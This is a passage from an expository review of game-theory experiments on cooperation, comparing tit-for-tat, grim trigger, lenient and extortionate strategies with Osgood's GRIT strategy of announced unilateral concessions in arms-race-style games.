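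Grim trigger shows why forgiveness mattered. It deters defection more strongly than tit-for-tat because it never cooperates again after the opponent defects once. But Axelrod reports that it finished seventh of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the worst of the 39 entries that were never the first to defect. Its opponents did not know about the threat until they had triggered it, and many had defected only to see what would happen.

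The tournaments are weaker evidence about people. Experts and computer hobbyists devised the entries, and a strategy's score depends on which others are entered. Rossetti and Hilbe note that later tournaments, with different entrants and error rates, have not always favoured tit-for-tat. Axelrod's tournaments also had no errors in carrying out moves or in reporting them to the opponent.

### Why matchers get stuck

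Suppose two strict matchers have both just defected. Each copies the other, so both defect and earn nothing for the rest of the game. This can happen even if each is willing to cooperate as soon as the other does, because tit-for-tat makes an unprompted cooperative move only in the first round.

A single cooperative move does not get two matching players out of mutual defection. If player A cooperates once and then returns to matching, B cooperates in the next round, but A copies B's earlier defection. They then take turns defecting while the other cooperates. A has to cooperate twice in a row, so that A is still cooperating when B responds to the first move. After that, matching keeps them both cooperating.

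A gives up 20 units on the first move and, if B always defects, another 20 on the second. With a continuation probability of 0.9, A can expect to gain 160 units if B is a matcher and to lose 38 if B always defects, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance that B is a matcher exceeds about one in five. Osgood advised continuing initiatives even when they go unanswered, which would lead A to make the second move. This is one argument for combining GRIT with tit-for-tat.

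Mistakes cause a different problem. In this example both players are matchers, and A defects by accident in the second round:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | 40 | −20 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | −20 | 40 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 40 | −20 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | −20 | 40 |

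Whether A really defected or B only thought so, the players now take turns defecting, and each averages 10 units a round instead of 20. Only another mistake can end the alternation. They return to mutual cooperation if the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, and fall into mutual defection if the player who was about to cooperate defects. Over a very long game in which both are equally prone to rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns. Each then averages 10 units a round, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes delay this result but do not prevent it.

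One remedy from evolutionary theory is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they made different ones. After A's mistake, both players defect once and then both cooperate again. But with the payoffs used here, the rule deters defection only weakly, because a deliberate defector gains 20 units, loses 20 in the next round and is then forgiven. Rossetti and Hilbe found little sign in the experiments that people use it, perhaps because cooperating just after a mutual defection seems odd.

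### Leniency and forgiveness

People have other ways of coping with mistakes. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 subjects play repeated games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In most treatments, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when this happened to their own move but not when it happened to their partner's. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

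Fudenberg and colleagues measured two habits. Leniency meant continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness meant returning to cooperation after punishing a partner. With the benefit set at 8 units, they also varied the error rate:

| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
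| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were much more patient when a defection might be an accident, and many explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. This patience kept cooperation as high as it was without errors when the error rate was 1/16, but not when it was 1/8. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

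Fudenberg and colleagues also simulated how much each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies their subjects used. With a benefit of 8 units and an error rate of 1/8, "tit-for-two-tats", which defects only after two defections in a row, earned 29.7 units a game. Strict tit-for-tat earned 29.0, unconditional cooperation 28.1, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. The lenient strategy thus earned only about 2 per cent more than strict matching. A likely reason is that most of the other players were lenient, so a strict matcher's mistakes set off shorter runs of retaliation than they would have against another strict matcher.

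Leniency is less profitable when there is less to gain from cooperation. A benefit of 4 units gives payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, one-tenth of those used throughout this section. In that treatment, a lenient form of grim trigger earned the most of the strategies people actually used, at 9.0 units. Tit-for-tat earned 8.7, only slightly more than constant defection at 8.5. With a benefit of 3 units, constant defection earned the most and unconditional cooperation lost money.

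An opponent can also exploit leniency. Against tit-for-two-tats, a player who defects every other round is never punished. With payoffs of 40, 20, 0 and −20, that player averages 30 units a round and the lenient player averages zero. The subjects hardly ever tried this, but a rival with more at stake might look harder for this strategy.

This patience seems to depend on how a player explains a defection and what he expects to gain, rather than on kindness. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, had 278 of the same subjects divide money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave more were no more lenient in the repeated game. Most subjects said their own long-run earnings mattered more to them than helping their partner or doing the right thing. Subjects who tended to attribute an unprovoked defection to error were more cooperative, so rivals who assume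 the worst of each other may be less likely to overlook one.

Newer experiments are consistent with this. Rossetti and Hilbe cite work by Gill and Rosokha (2020), who found that people choose more lenient strategies when mutual cooperation pays more, and by Li and colleagues (2022), who again found that patient strategies with longer memories are popular when moves can go wrong. Li and colleagues also proposed a rule called cumulative reciprocity, in which a player counts how often the other has exploited him, subtracts how often he has exploited the other, and defects only when the balance passes a limit such as three. A single mistake therefore goes unpunished, and accidental defections on the two sides tend to cancel out, but someone who keeps defecting soon pushes the balance past the limit.

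### Generosity and extortion

A player who matches the other side's moves aims for an equal result, but in 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can also aim for an unequal one. A player using one of their "zero-determinant" strategies cooperates with a set probability after each possible outcome of the last round. The right probabilities can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does.

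Two experiments compared an extortionate strategy of this kind with a generous one. Both used payoffs of 5 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The programs cooperated with these probabilities:

| After a round in which | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.692 | 1 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 0.182 |
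| Only the human cooperated | 0.538 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0.364 |

For every point the extortionate program earns above the mutual-defection score of 1, the human earns only a third of a point above it. When the pair falls short of the mutual-cooperation score of 3, the generous program loses three times as much as the human does.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had people play 60 rounds without telling them that the opponent was a computer. People cooperated half as often with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and the generous program earned more. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the opposite result with 64 students who played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and its human partners 1.70, while the generous program averaged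 2.26 and its partners 2.75. People cooperated about equally often with both programs, 68 per cent of the time with the extortionate one and 65 per cent with the generous one.

A player who cares only about points has about as much reason to cooperate with the extortionate program as with the generous one. In the long run, always cooperating with the extortionate program earns an average of about 1.9 points a round, while always defecting earns 1. With the generous program, the averages are 3 and about 2.2. Cooperation therefore adds roughly 0.9 points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Xu and colleagues' students behaved as if they cared only about points. Hilbe and colleagues' subjects apparently also minded the unequal division, and gave up points rather than accept it.

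Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations: their students had longer to learn, and they knew that no person was taking advantage of them. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it can't separate the two. But in the first 100 rounds, the students were already cooperating 56 per cent of the time with the extortionate program, compared with 51 per cent for the generous one. Cooperation with both programs then rose by about 20 percentage points, so the extra time made the students more cooperative in general but did not close the gap between the programs. That makes it more likely that knowing they were playing a computer was decisive, although the two studies also used different groups of people. A rival who believes that another person or government is extorting him may refuse to cooperate even when refusing leaves him worse off.

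## Does GRIT produce more cooperation than matching or standing firm?

Two matchers who have settled into mutual defection stay there until one of them makes a unilateral concession. GRIT calls for such concessions, so it should have an advantage over matching in these deadlocks. But a player who keeps conceding also gives the other side more chances to exploit him. Experimenters have studied this trade-off by observing pairs of real players playing freely and by having subjects play against programs that follow one strategy or the other.

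### What real pairs did unaided

In the 20-chip game, Pilisuk and colleagues gave the players no strategy to follow. By the last five of the 55 plays, 26 of the 64 pairs had locked into cooperation and 17 into defection, while 21 had settled on neither. The groups already differed in the first five plays, which all but the top row of this table describe:

| | Ended in cooperation | Ended in defection | Ended in neither |
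|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 17 | 21 |
| Average chips a player turned over per play | 8.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Pairs in which only one player turned over more than half his chips | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs whose totals differed by 25 chips or more | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The third row seems at first to favour unilateral concessions. In 14 pairs, one player went more than halfway early on and the other did not. Ten of those pairs (71 per cent) ended in cooperation, compared with 16 of the other 50 (32 per cent), a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the last row, 58 per cent of the lopsided pairs ended in cooperation, compared with 37 per cent of the rest, but chance could easily explain that gap.

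The partners of these generous players were not especially selfish, however. In the pairs that ended in cooperation, the less cooperative player turned over an average of 6.6 chips in the early plays, which implies that the more cooperative player turned over about 10.4. In the pairs that ended in defection, even the more cooperative player turned over only 5.6. Under the payoff rule, the more cooperative player in a successful pair would have earned about 2.8 units a play and his partner 14.2, compared with 2.4 and 7.2 in the pairs that ended in defection. The generous player in a successful pair therefore gave away more than the more cooperative player in a hostile pair but earned no less, because his partner was giving something back.

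The timing of individual moves shows the same thing. Pilisuk and colleagues counted any play in which someone turned over at least ten chips as a cooperative gesture. Both players seldom made one on the same play, but pairs that did so even once in the early plays were likely to end up cooperating. One-sided gestures were more common in all three groups. Players in the hostile pairs made some in the first five plays, got no response and largely stopped in the next five. In the pairs that never settled, gestures became more frequent in plays six to ten, but usually only one player was making them. In the successful pairs, both players tended to make gestures early, and often each had once disarmed much further than the other.

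Pilisuk and colleagues concluded that someone has to make the first move, but that a concession does not lead to lasting cooperation unless the other player returns it quickly. The quick response may not be what produced the lasting cooperation, because players who returned a gesture at once may have been willing to cooperate from the start. Most players whose gestures went unanswered stopped making them, so these data also can't show whether continuing, as Osgood advised, would have worked.

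Some subjects needed time to understand what a concession meant. One said he first thought his partner was stupid for letting him win, and only later realized the partner was trying to get them both to turn over more factories. An unexplained concession is ambiguous, which is a reason to expect Osgood's announcements to help.

Personality explained little. Pilisuk and colleagues found no significant differences among the three groups in self-acceptance, tolerance for ambiguity, internationalism or willingness to take financial and social risks. Pairs in which both players were comfortable with ambiguity ended in cooperation more often, but this was one positive result among many comparisons. This result fits the behaviour of the hostile pairs, who were cautious rather than treacherous and hardly ever tried cooperating after their first few attempts.

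The pace of the opening mattered more. Half of the pairs began with 15 slow games, in which each player made his decision in 20 moves and could turn over no more than two chips at a time. The partner saw only the final position. These pairs then played 40 ordinary games, in which each player made his whole choice at once. The other half played the same games in the reverse order. The pairs that began slowly were considerably more likely to end up cooperating, although the payoffs were identical.

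Everyone played the same number of slow and fast games, and the pairs that began slowly were playing the fast version by the time Pilisuk and colleagues classified them. The slow games must therefore have had an early effect that lasted through 40 faster plays. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave players time to reconsider the situation and see that they shared an interest. But they also pointed out a more mechanical explanation. Every player started fully armed, so a slow game gave him 20 chances to disarm, and he may have found it hard to do nothing 20 times. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to start the players disarmed and see whether slow games made them arm.

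The result suggests that the first few exchanges strongly influence the rest of the game, and that people handle them better when they are not rushed. It is not evidence that GRIT's small steps work, because the partner never saw the steps and could not respond to them.

Players whose chips were called missiles and factories formed about as many cooperative, hostile and unsettled pairs as players with plain chips. The labels mattered somewhat in combination with pace. Fast openings tended to produce hostile pairs, especially when the chips represented weapons. Otherwise, students seem to have responded to the payoffs and to each other rather than to the story. That makes abstract games easier to compare with arms-race games, but it also suggests that labels do little to put students in the position of a government.

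### Conciliatory programs and matching programs

Pilisuk and Skolnick ran the first direct test of Osgood's proposal in 1968. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) describes an arms-race game that, unlike the 20-chip game, allowed inspections and surprise attacks. Before the move that determined the payoffs, a player could ask to inspect the other's armaments, and the other could refuse.

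After the 20-chip experiment, Pilisuk and colleagues planned to add inspections so that players could signal their intentions without giving anything up. But real players tended to use the inspections to deceive. Inspections took place before the final move, so a player could presumably look peaceful and then rearm. Some players also attacked first out of fear of the other side, even when the attack had almost no chance of success. Greed can't explain such attacks, so reducing a rival's fear could be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce his temptation.

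In two of the conditions, Pilisuk replaced one of the players with a stooge who followed either a strict matching strategy or a conciliatory one. Both strategies were markedly effective in moving subjects towards mutual disarmament. This supports Osgood's approach but does not show that it works better than matching. Both stooges also followed a consistent rule, which real players often did not, and part of their success may have come from being predictable.

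Lindskold and Collins found a clearer difference. Their GRIT program drew more cooperation than silent tit-for-tat, a competitive program that made deceitful announcements, or a control that cooperated half the time. The comparison with the control is important because the control was neither hostile nor responsive, whereas any honest opponent could look good next to a deceitful one.

GRIT's lead over tit-for-tat is harder to explain by incentives, because the tit-for-tat program punished every defection and the GRIT program punished only some. With payoffs of 40, 20, 0 and −20, defecting earns more than cooperating unless the program retaliates more than half the time. Tit-for-tat always retaliates, but a milder GRIT program might not do so often enough. If subjects cared only about money and understood both programs, GRIT could at best have equalled tit-for-tat. Its advantage must have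 come from something else, such as subjects understanding better what the program was doing, believing it was friendly, or being reluctant to exploit someone who had openly declared good intentions.

Lindskold and Collins had particular reason to test groups, because earlier research had found that groups prefer less conciliatory ways of influencing an opponent than individuals do and sometimes cooperate less. In Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment, teams of three had increasingly exploited the unconditional cooperator as the game went on. GRIT nevertheless drew more cooperation than the other programs from both groups and individuals, and Lindskold and Collins concluded that it works equally well on both. This result is good evidence that GRIT can work on groups. The claim that it works equally well on both is weaker, because if they divided their subjects evenly, only eight groups and eight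 individuals faced each program. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate difference between groups and individuals.

### Are the messages doing the work?

Lindskold and Collins's comparison has a serious weakness. The GRIT program announced its general intention and its particular moves, while the tit-for-tat program could not communicate. GRIT might have produced more cooperation because concessions work better than matching, or because any strategy works better when the player explains it. A matcher could also announce that he will cooperate for as long as the other player does.

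Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, separated the effects of strategy and communication. Forty men and forty women played against a simulated opponent that used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and that either communicated or did not. Betz described the game as an arms race and used six levels of cooperation instead of two, so that the opponent could make a partial concession.

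Betz found that GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and that GRIT with messages drew more than any of the other three combinations. Messages alone can't explain GRIT's advantage, because tit-for-tat with messages drew less cooperation than GRIT with messages. But the result doesn't show that GRIT works without messages. The same pattern would appear if, hypothetically, GRIT with messages drew 70 per cent cooperation and the other three combinations each drew 50. GRIT would then average 60 per cent to tit-for-tat's 50, even though silent GRIT did no better than silent tit-for-tat. Betz concluded that GRIT needs explicit communication to be fully effective.

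Messages help GRIT more than they help tit-for-tat, possibly because a matcher's moves are easier to interpret. If a player keeps copying the other's last move, the other can work out the rule by watching. A concession after a defection is more puzzling, as the subject in the 20-chip game found, and might be a mistake, a trick or a sign of weakness. A message can rule out some of these interpretations, and the player can then confirm it by doing what he said. The difference may also depend on what the messages contained, since a GRIT player can announce an initiative, while a matcher can only describe a conditional policy.

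GRIT was more successful but was also exploited more often. It can produce more cooperation in total and still lose more often to people who do not cooperate, because a subject who always defects can exploit a matcher only once, while a GRIT player who makes three more unprompted concessions gives him three more opportunities. Communication reduced subjects' deception of the GRIT player, and Betz suggested that more communication might reduce exploitation further.

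Betz also thought GRIT might need modifications to protect the player who uses it. Adding tit-for-tat's automatic response to defection is an obvious one, but it brought no advantage over standard GRIT in a later six-choice game with 120 subjects. This may be because GRIT already includes some retaliation, so a stricter rule adds little deterrence and makes the conciliatory message less convincing.

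### When each side misjudges what the other wants

All of these experiments used some form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each player really is better off exploiting a cooperative rival. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) argued that this was the wrong model of the nuclear arms race. Plous proposed a "perceptual dilemma" instead, in which both sides prefer mutual disarmament to every other outcome, but each believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

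The following numbers illustrate the idea. The middle column gives the real value of each outcome to one side, and the right-hand column gives the value that its rival imagines it has:

| Outcome for this side | Real value | Value its rival imagines |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 20 | 20 |
| It arms alone | 10 | 40 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It disarms alone | −20 | −20 |

The two columns differ in only one place, but that is enough to cause an arms race. Each side looks at the right-hand column and concludes that its rival will arm whatever happens, since 40 is more than 20 and 0 is more than −20. Its best response is then to arm too, getting 0 instead of −20. Both sides therefore arm, and each sees the other doing what an aggressive rival would do, so neither learns that its belief was wrong.

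With these values, a side should disarm if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival will do the same. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, it should stay armed however confident it is that the rival will disarm. A concession can therefore succeed in a perceptual dilemma simply by changing the rival's beliefs, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival also needs a reason not to exploit it, such as future rounds, fear of retaliation or a sense of obligation.

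Plous's evidence came from a survey of the United States Senate and of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, together with a review of American and Soviet political declarations. It suggested that a perceptual dilemma described the arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma. The Soviet half of the evidence is weaker because the stand-ins may not have shared the preferences of the people who made Soviet policy. Declarations are also weak evidence, because a government that secretly hoped to arm alone would still say it wanted everyone to disarm. Saying so would do it no harm and might persuade the other side to disarm first. The senators' answers are more direct evidence, but politicians may prefer to think of themselves as peaceful.

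Australian researchers surveyed members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace groups in their own country, who more often saw the relationship between the superpowers as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma. These outsiders could have misjudged what the superpowers wanted, just as the superpowers could misjudge each other, so the finding does not refute Plous. It does show that many people held the belief Plous considered mistaken, and that a government would find it hard to be sure which situation it was in.

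*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), an experimental sequel to an earlier paper of the same title, tested whether people respond differently to concessions in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual dilemma. Subjects played one of the two games against an opponent who used one of two strategies. Status Quo matched the subject's moves throughout. Disarmament Initiatives cooperated unconditionally for a time and then switched to matching, so the strategies differed mainly in the opening period of concessions.

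Matching kept subjects' moves, attitudes and emotions competitive in both situations, even in the perceptual dilemma, where they would have done best by disarming together. Because a matcher answered each hostile move with another, subjects saw no evidence that mutual disarmament was possible. Disarmament Initiatives drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

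Some of that second result follows from the payoffs. In a perceptual dilemma, a selfish player who believes the opponent will cooperate earns the most by cooperating, so he needs no goodwill to return the concession. In a prisoner's dilemma, he can earn more by exploiting the concession, at least until the opponent begins to match. The experiment is therefore better evidence that concessions can correct a false belief than that they can make a greedy opponent generous. It is still useful, because subjects could have dismissed the concessions as a trick.

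Matching failed in this experiment, which seems to conflict with Pilisuk's result, where a matching stooge moved subjects towards disarmament. The most likely explanation is that the games began differently. A matcher can only return what he gets, so he does well with someone who experiments with cooperation and badly with someone who has already decided to fight. Plous was interested in subjects who were locked into conflict.

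In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. He concluded that a player should generally reciprocate the other side's moves, but make unilateral concessions when the two have become locked in mutual competition. This conclusion fits both results and implies that GRIT and matching are suited to different stages of a conflict.

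### How large and how lasting the advantage is

The experiments provide better evidence of which strategies produce more cooperation than of how much more they produce. A rough calculation shows how large the differences had to be to pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. If Lindskold and Collins assigned 16 participants to each program, counting a group as one, two programs had to differ by at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Betz compared about 40 subjects facing GRIT with 40 facing tit-for-tat, so a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations was enough. If individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, these minimum differences would be about 18 and 11 points.

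Those effects are substantial, but small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect. If GRIT's true advantage over tit-for-tat were 10 points, an experiment like Lindskold and Collins's would find a significant difference only about one time in five, and when it did, the observed difference would have to be well above 10 points. Two laboratories found GRIT ahead, which makes a real advantage more likely, but matching and conciliation both did well in Pilisuk's experiment, which is a reason to expect a modest one.

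Concessions may also increase the opponent's cooperation yet reduce the earnings of the player who makes them. With payoffs of 40, 20, 0 and −20, a player's average earnings per round are 40 times the opponent's cooperation rate minus 20 times his own. If a matcher and his opponent both cooperate half the time, each earns 10 units a round. A GRIT player who cooperates 80 per cent of the time has to raise the opponent's rate to 65 per cent to earn the same 10 units. If he raises it only to 60 per cent, he gets more cooperation than the matcher but earns 8 units, while the opponent earns 20.

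Whether that counts as success depends on what the initiator wants. The pair now earns 28 units instead of 20, so a government concerned mainly with reducing the danger of war might accept this result. A government worried about falling behind its rival would not, because the gap has grown from nothing to 12 units a round. Measuring only the subject's cooperation can't distinguish these two judgements, so Betz's separate finding about exploitation matters.

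Lindskold and Collins provide the most direct test of how long the advantage lasts, because all four of their programs cooperated silently on the last ten trials. The subjects who had met GRIT remained more cooperative at first, but the difference disappeared towards the end of the block. The other subjects may have begun to cooperate with an opponent who was now friendly, which would mean that GRIT brought people to cooperation sooner. Alternatively, those who had met GRIT may have begun to cooperate less, which would mean that its effect faded once the announcements and the retaliation stopped.

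This final block was a severe test in one respect, because the programs cooperated whatever the subject did, whereas a real rival would react. In the 20-chip game, many pairs that started well were still cooperating dozens of plays later. Even a brief advantage from GRIT could therefore last between two real players, if it led both to cooperate before they settled into conflict.

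## Which parts of GRIT do the work, and on whom?

GRIT combines announcements, cooperative moves and some retaliation, so comparing the whole package with tit-for-tat can't show which part changed the subjects' behaviour. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, and various co-authors ran most of the experiments that tried to separate the effects of these parts, between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

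Several of these experiments used three blocks of ten trials, as Lindskold and Collins had. The programmed opponent cooperated half the time in the first block, followed the strategy under test in the second, and always cooperated in the third. Subjects therefore encountered the strategy after ten trials with an opponent whose behaviour was hard to interpret.

### The announcement

A GRIT player can announce a general policy, a particular move, or both. *The Essential Elements of Communication in the GRIT Strategy* (Lindskold, Han and Betz, 1986) separated the effects of the two kinds of announcement. Subjects cooperated more when the player declared an overall intention to reduce conflict, whether or not messages about particular moves followed. Without that declaration, those messages were ineffective.

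The payoffs may explain this. With payoffs of 40, 20, 0 and −20, a subject who learns only that his opponent will cooperate on the next trial knows that he can earn 40 by defecting or 20 by cooperating. He no longer has to fear losing 20, but he is as tempted to defect as before. A general announcement also covers later trials, so he could lose future cooperation by defecting now. If he thinks that defecting will prevent five further trials of mutual cooperation, he can expect to gain 20 units now and lose 100 later.

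Osgood wanted governments to announce both the policy and each step. The 1986 result is weak evidence against that advice, because a subject in a laboratory sees every move as soon as the opponent makes it. Announcing each step may be more useful when a rival could overlook a concession or fail to connect it with the policy.

The announcement can also be conditional or unconditional. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, tested both kinds on 48 subjects. After the tenth trial, some subjects received a handwritten note in which the opponent said he would cooperate if they did. Others received a note in which he said he would cooperate, with no condition attached, and a third group received no note.

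The conditional note is safer to send, but it describes a tit-for-tat player, who does nothing to break a deadlock. When the players choose at the same time, the sender can keep his word on the next trial only by guessing what the subject will do. The unconditional note avoids this problem, and the subject can check it against the next move, but he also learns from it that he can defect safely. In Betz's later experiment, tit-for-tat with messages drew less cooperation than GRIT with messages. This favours the unconditional approach, although the two players differed in their moves as well as their messages.

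### Retaliation

Osgood insisted that the initiator keep the capacity to retaliate. One reason is that an offer of peace may be more believable from a player who has already shown he will defend himself. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, tested this with 60 women. At first, each subject could warn her opponent that she would take ten points from him if he did not cooperate. When she carried out the threat, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. He then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate.

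Subjects were more cooperative in the first block of promises when their opponent had taken exactly ten points than when he had taken 5 or 20. Taking ten points was an equal response, which seems to have shown subjects that the opponent would neither submit nor escalate. Lindskold and colleagues interpreted the result in terms of a norm of reciprocity. Fear can't explain it, because the 20-point opponent had shown that he could do the most damage. Milder treatment didn't simply earn more goodwill either, since the 5-point opponent got less cooperation than the 10-point one.

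The opponent who never retaliated does not fit this explanation neatly, because his promises were not significantly less effective than those of the opponent who retaliated equally. Perhaps the subjects thought he was deliberately holding back, while they saw a 5-point penalty as a feeble attempt at revenge. But if the experimenters divided the subjects evenly, only 15 women met each opponent, and a difference of up to about 0.7 standard deviations between two groups would usually not have been statistically significant. The result therefore does not show that earlier retaliation is unnecessary.

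The advantage of equal retaliation soon disappeared. Lindskold and colleagues suggested this was because the opponent kept cooperating even when a subject exploited his promises. A reputation for resolve apparently fades once the other side sees that exploitation goes unpunished.

Some retaliation during the conciliatory phase may thus be necessary, but more is not always better, since adding tit-for-tat to GRIT brought no gain in the six-choice game with 120 subjects. The two results are compatible if subjects need to see exploitation punished sometimes but not every time. No experiment described here varied the frequency of retaliation within GRIT in small steps, which would directly test how much is enough.

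### Moving first, and from strength or weakness

A player who announces a concession and then makes it gives the other side a chance to exploit him knowingly. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, varied how exposed the initiator was. The 96 subjects, half of them women, chose before the programmed opponent, after it or at the same time. In the middle ten trials, the opponent either used GRIT with some retaliation or continued to cooperate half the time. The order of moves changes what could keep a subject from cooperating:

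| Order | What the subject knows about the opponent's move | Possible reasons to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent first | He has seen it | Greed |
| Both together | He has only the announcement | Greed or fear |
| Subject first | He has only the announcement | Greed or fear |

GRIT worked even when the initiator moved first. A subject who moved second had no reason to fear the −20 and could take the 40 with certainty, so GRIT must do more than remove fear. The subject might have valued future cooperation, expected some retaliation or felt that he owed the initiator something. The result is less surprising than it looks, however, because a GRIT player announces his move in every version of the game, and anyone who believes him knows what he will do and can exploit him even when he doesn't move first.

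The control is weak because an opponent who cooperates half the time probably gives the subject fewer benefits than a GRIT player does. The comparison therefore can't show whether subjects were responding to the strategy or just to more generous treatment.

The initiator's strength may also matter, and Lindskold and Aronoff studied both strong and weak initiators in *Conciliatory Strategies and Relative Power* (1980). A weak player's concession may look like surrender. A strong player's concession is more obviously voluntary, but the other side may suspect a trap or cooperate only out of fear. Suppose a strong initiator can fine anyone who exploits him 25 units. Exploiting him then earns 15 units instead of 40, which is less than the 20 earned by cooperating. If subjects cooperate more with this initiator than with one who can't impose fines, they may only be choosing the higher payoff. To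 test whether strength makes a concession more convincing, an experimenter has to give the initiator power and see how subjects respond when he doesn't use it.

In the 1976 experiment of Lindskold and colleagues, the opponent who took 20 points used more force than the subject had, and his promises were at first less effective than those of the opponent who took ten. Superior power may help an initiator, but using it just before making an offer seems to make the offer harder to believe.

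### Cooperators and competitors

GRIT would be of little use against a hostile rival if it worked only on people already inclined to cooperate. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 subjects as cooperators or competitors. After the usual ten trials in which the opponent cooperated half the time, the opponent used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation for ten more. Both types responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

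Unconditional cooperation failed even though that opponent cooperated on all ten trials. A GRIT player could not have cooperated more often and presumably cooperated less, so more generous treatment can't explain GRIT's success in this experiment, though it might in the 1979 one. The failure is also puzzling because Kuhlman and Marshello had found that people who care about the other player's earnings respond well to an unconditional cooperator.

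The ten erratic trials at the start may account for the difference. An opponent who cooperates at random half the time will sometimes cooperate several times in a row, so a subject needs a while to notice that a silent opponent has changed. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that the opponent has switched to full cooperation. Each cooperative move doubles the odds, so he would put the chance at just below half after three moves and at 78 per cent after five, when half of the ten-trial block is over. A GRIT player announces the change before his first cooperative move, and then only has to show that he meant it.

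Competitors were more likely than cooperators to think that people are generally competitive and untruthful. Some of their defections may therefore have come from pessimism about others rather than a wish to win, and pessimists can change their minds when they see new evidence. But they have less reason to believe an announcement, and may value a concession less because a rival offered it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. GRIT still worked on competitors, which suggests that they were paying attention to whether the opponent's moves matched his words.

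In the final ten trials, when every opponent cooperated silently, cooperators were somewhat more cooperative than competitors, so the difference in disposition had not gone away. GRIT may have given competitors a reason to behave differently for a time without changing what they wanted.

### After a hostile start

An opponent who cooperates half the time is confusing rather than hostile. Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986) gave subjects better reasons for distrust in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*. In two studies, 200 people played repeated trials of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated player who could send messages.

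In the first study, the player made the conflict worse in the opening trials in one of four ways. He ignored the subject's choices for a long time, defected on every trial, responded faster when the subject defected than when the subject cooperated, or used threats to make the subject cooperate and then exploited that cooperation. He then began a program of carefully explained conciliation, and subjects' cooperation rose significantly across all four conditions. In the second study, he opened with a threat, an insult or a challenge, and subjects again responded cooperatively when he turned to conciliation.

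These results are more encouraging than those of Deutsch's second experiment, in which a formerly hostile player who then responded kindly to every attack did somewhat worse than before. The player in the 1986 studies explained his change of course, which may be why the results differed. But he became conciliatory after every type of opening, so the studies measured the increase in cooperation by comparing the same people before and after. We can't tell from them how much of the increase the same cooperative moves would have produced without an explanation.

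At the end of the second study, the player stopped communicating and went back to defecting, and the subjects became highly competitive again. Deutsch had proposed a "crude law of social relations" that cooperation tends to breed more cooperation, and competition more competition. But Lindskold and colleagues concluded that one party can quickly change the atmosphere, in either direction, by acting in a way that clearly contradicts it. A concession can therefore work despite a bad history, but the initiator can't count on the goodwill he has built up to survive a return to hostility.

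### Reading intentions

These results suggest that people respond to what a concession reveals about the other player as well as to what they gain from it. Ten silent cooperative moves did little, but similar moves were effective with a general statement of intent. An equal penalty made later promises more convincing than a larger or smaller one did. Lindskold's 1978 review of the evidence, *Trust Development, the GRIT Proposal, and the Effects of Conciliatory Acts on Conflict and Cooperation*, had already given trust a central place. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange, starts from a theory that trust matters more as the parties' interests conflict more, which would make it especially valuable between rivals.

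A separate group, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), tested the idea directly, though not with GRIT. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, they asked why people cooperate so much more after talking to each other. Their 334 subjects in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once, for €12, €8, €4 or nothing, so nobody could reward or punish a partner later. Cooperating cost a subject €4 whatever the partner did.

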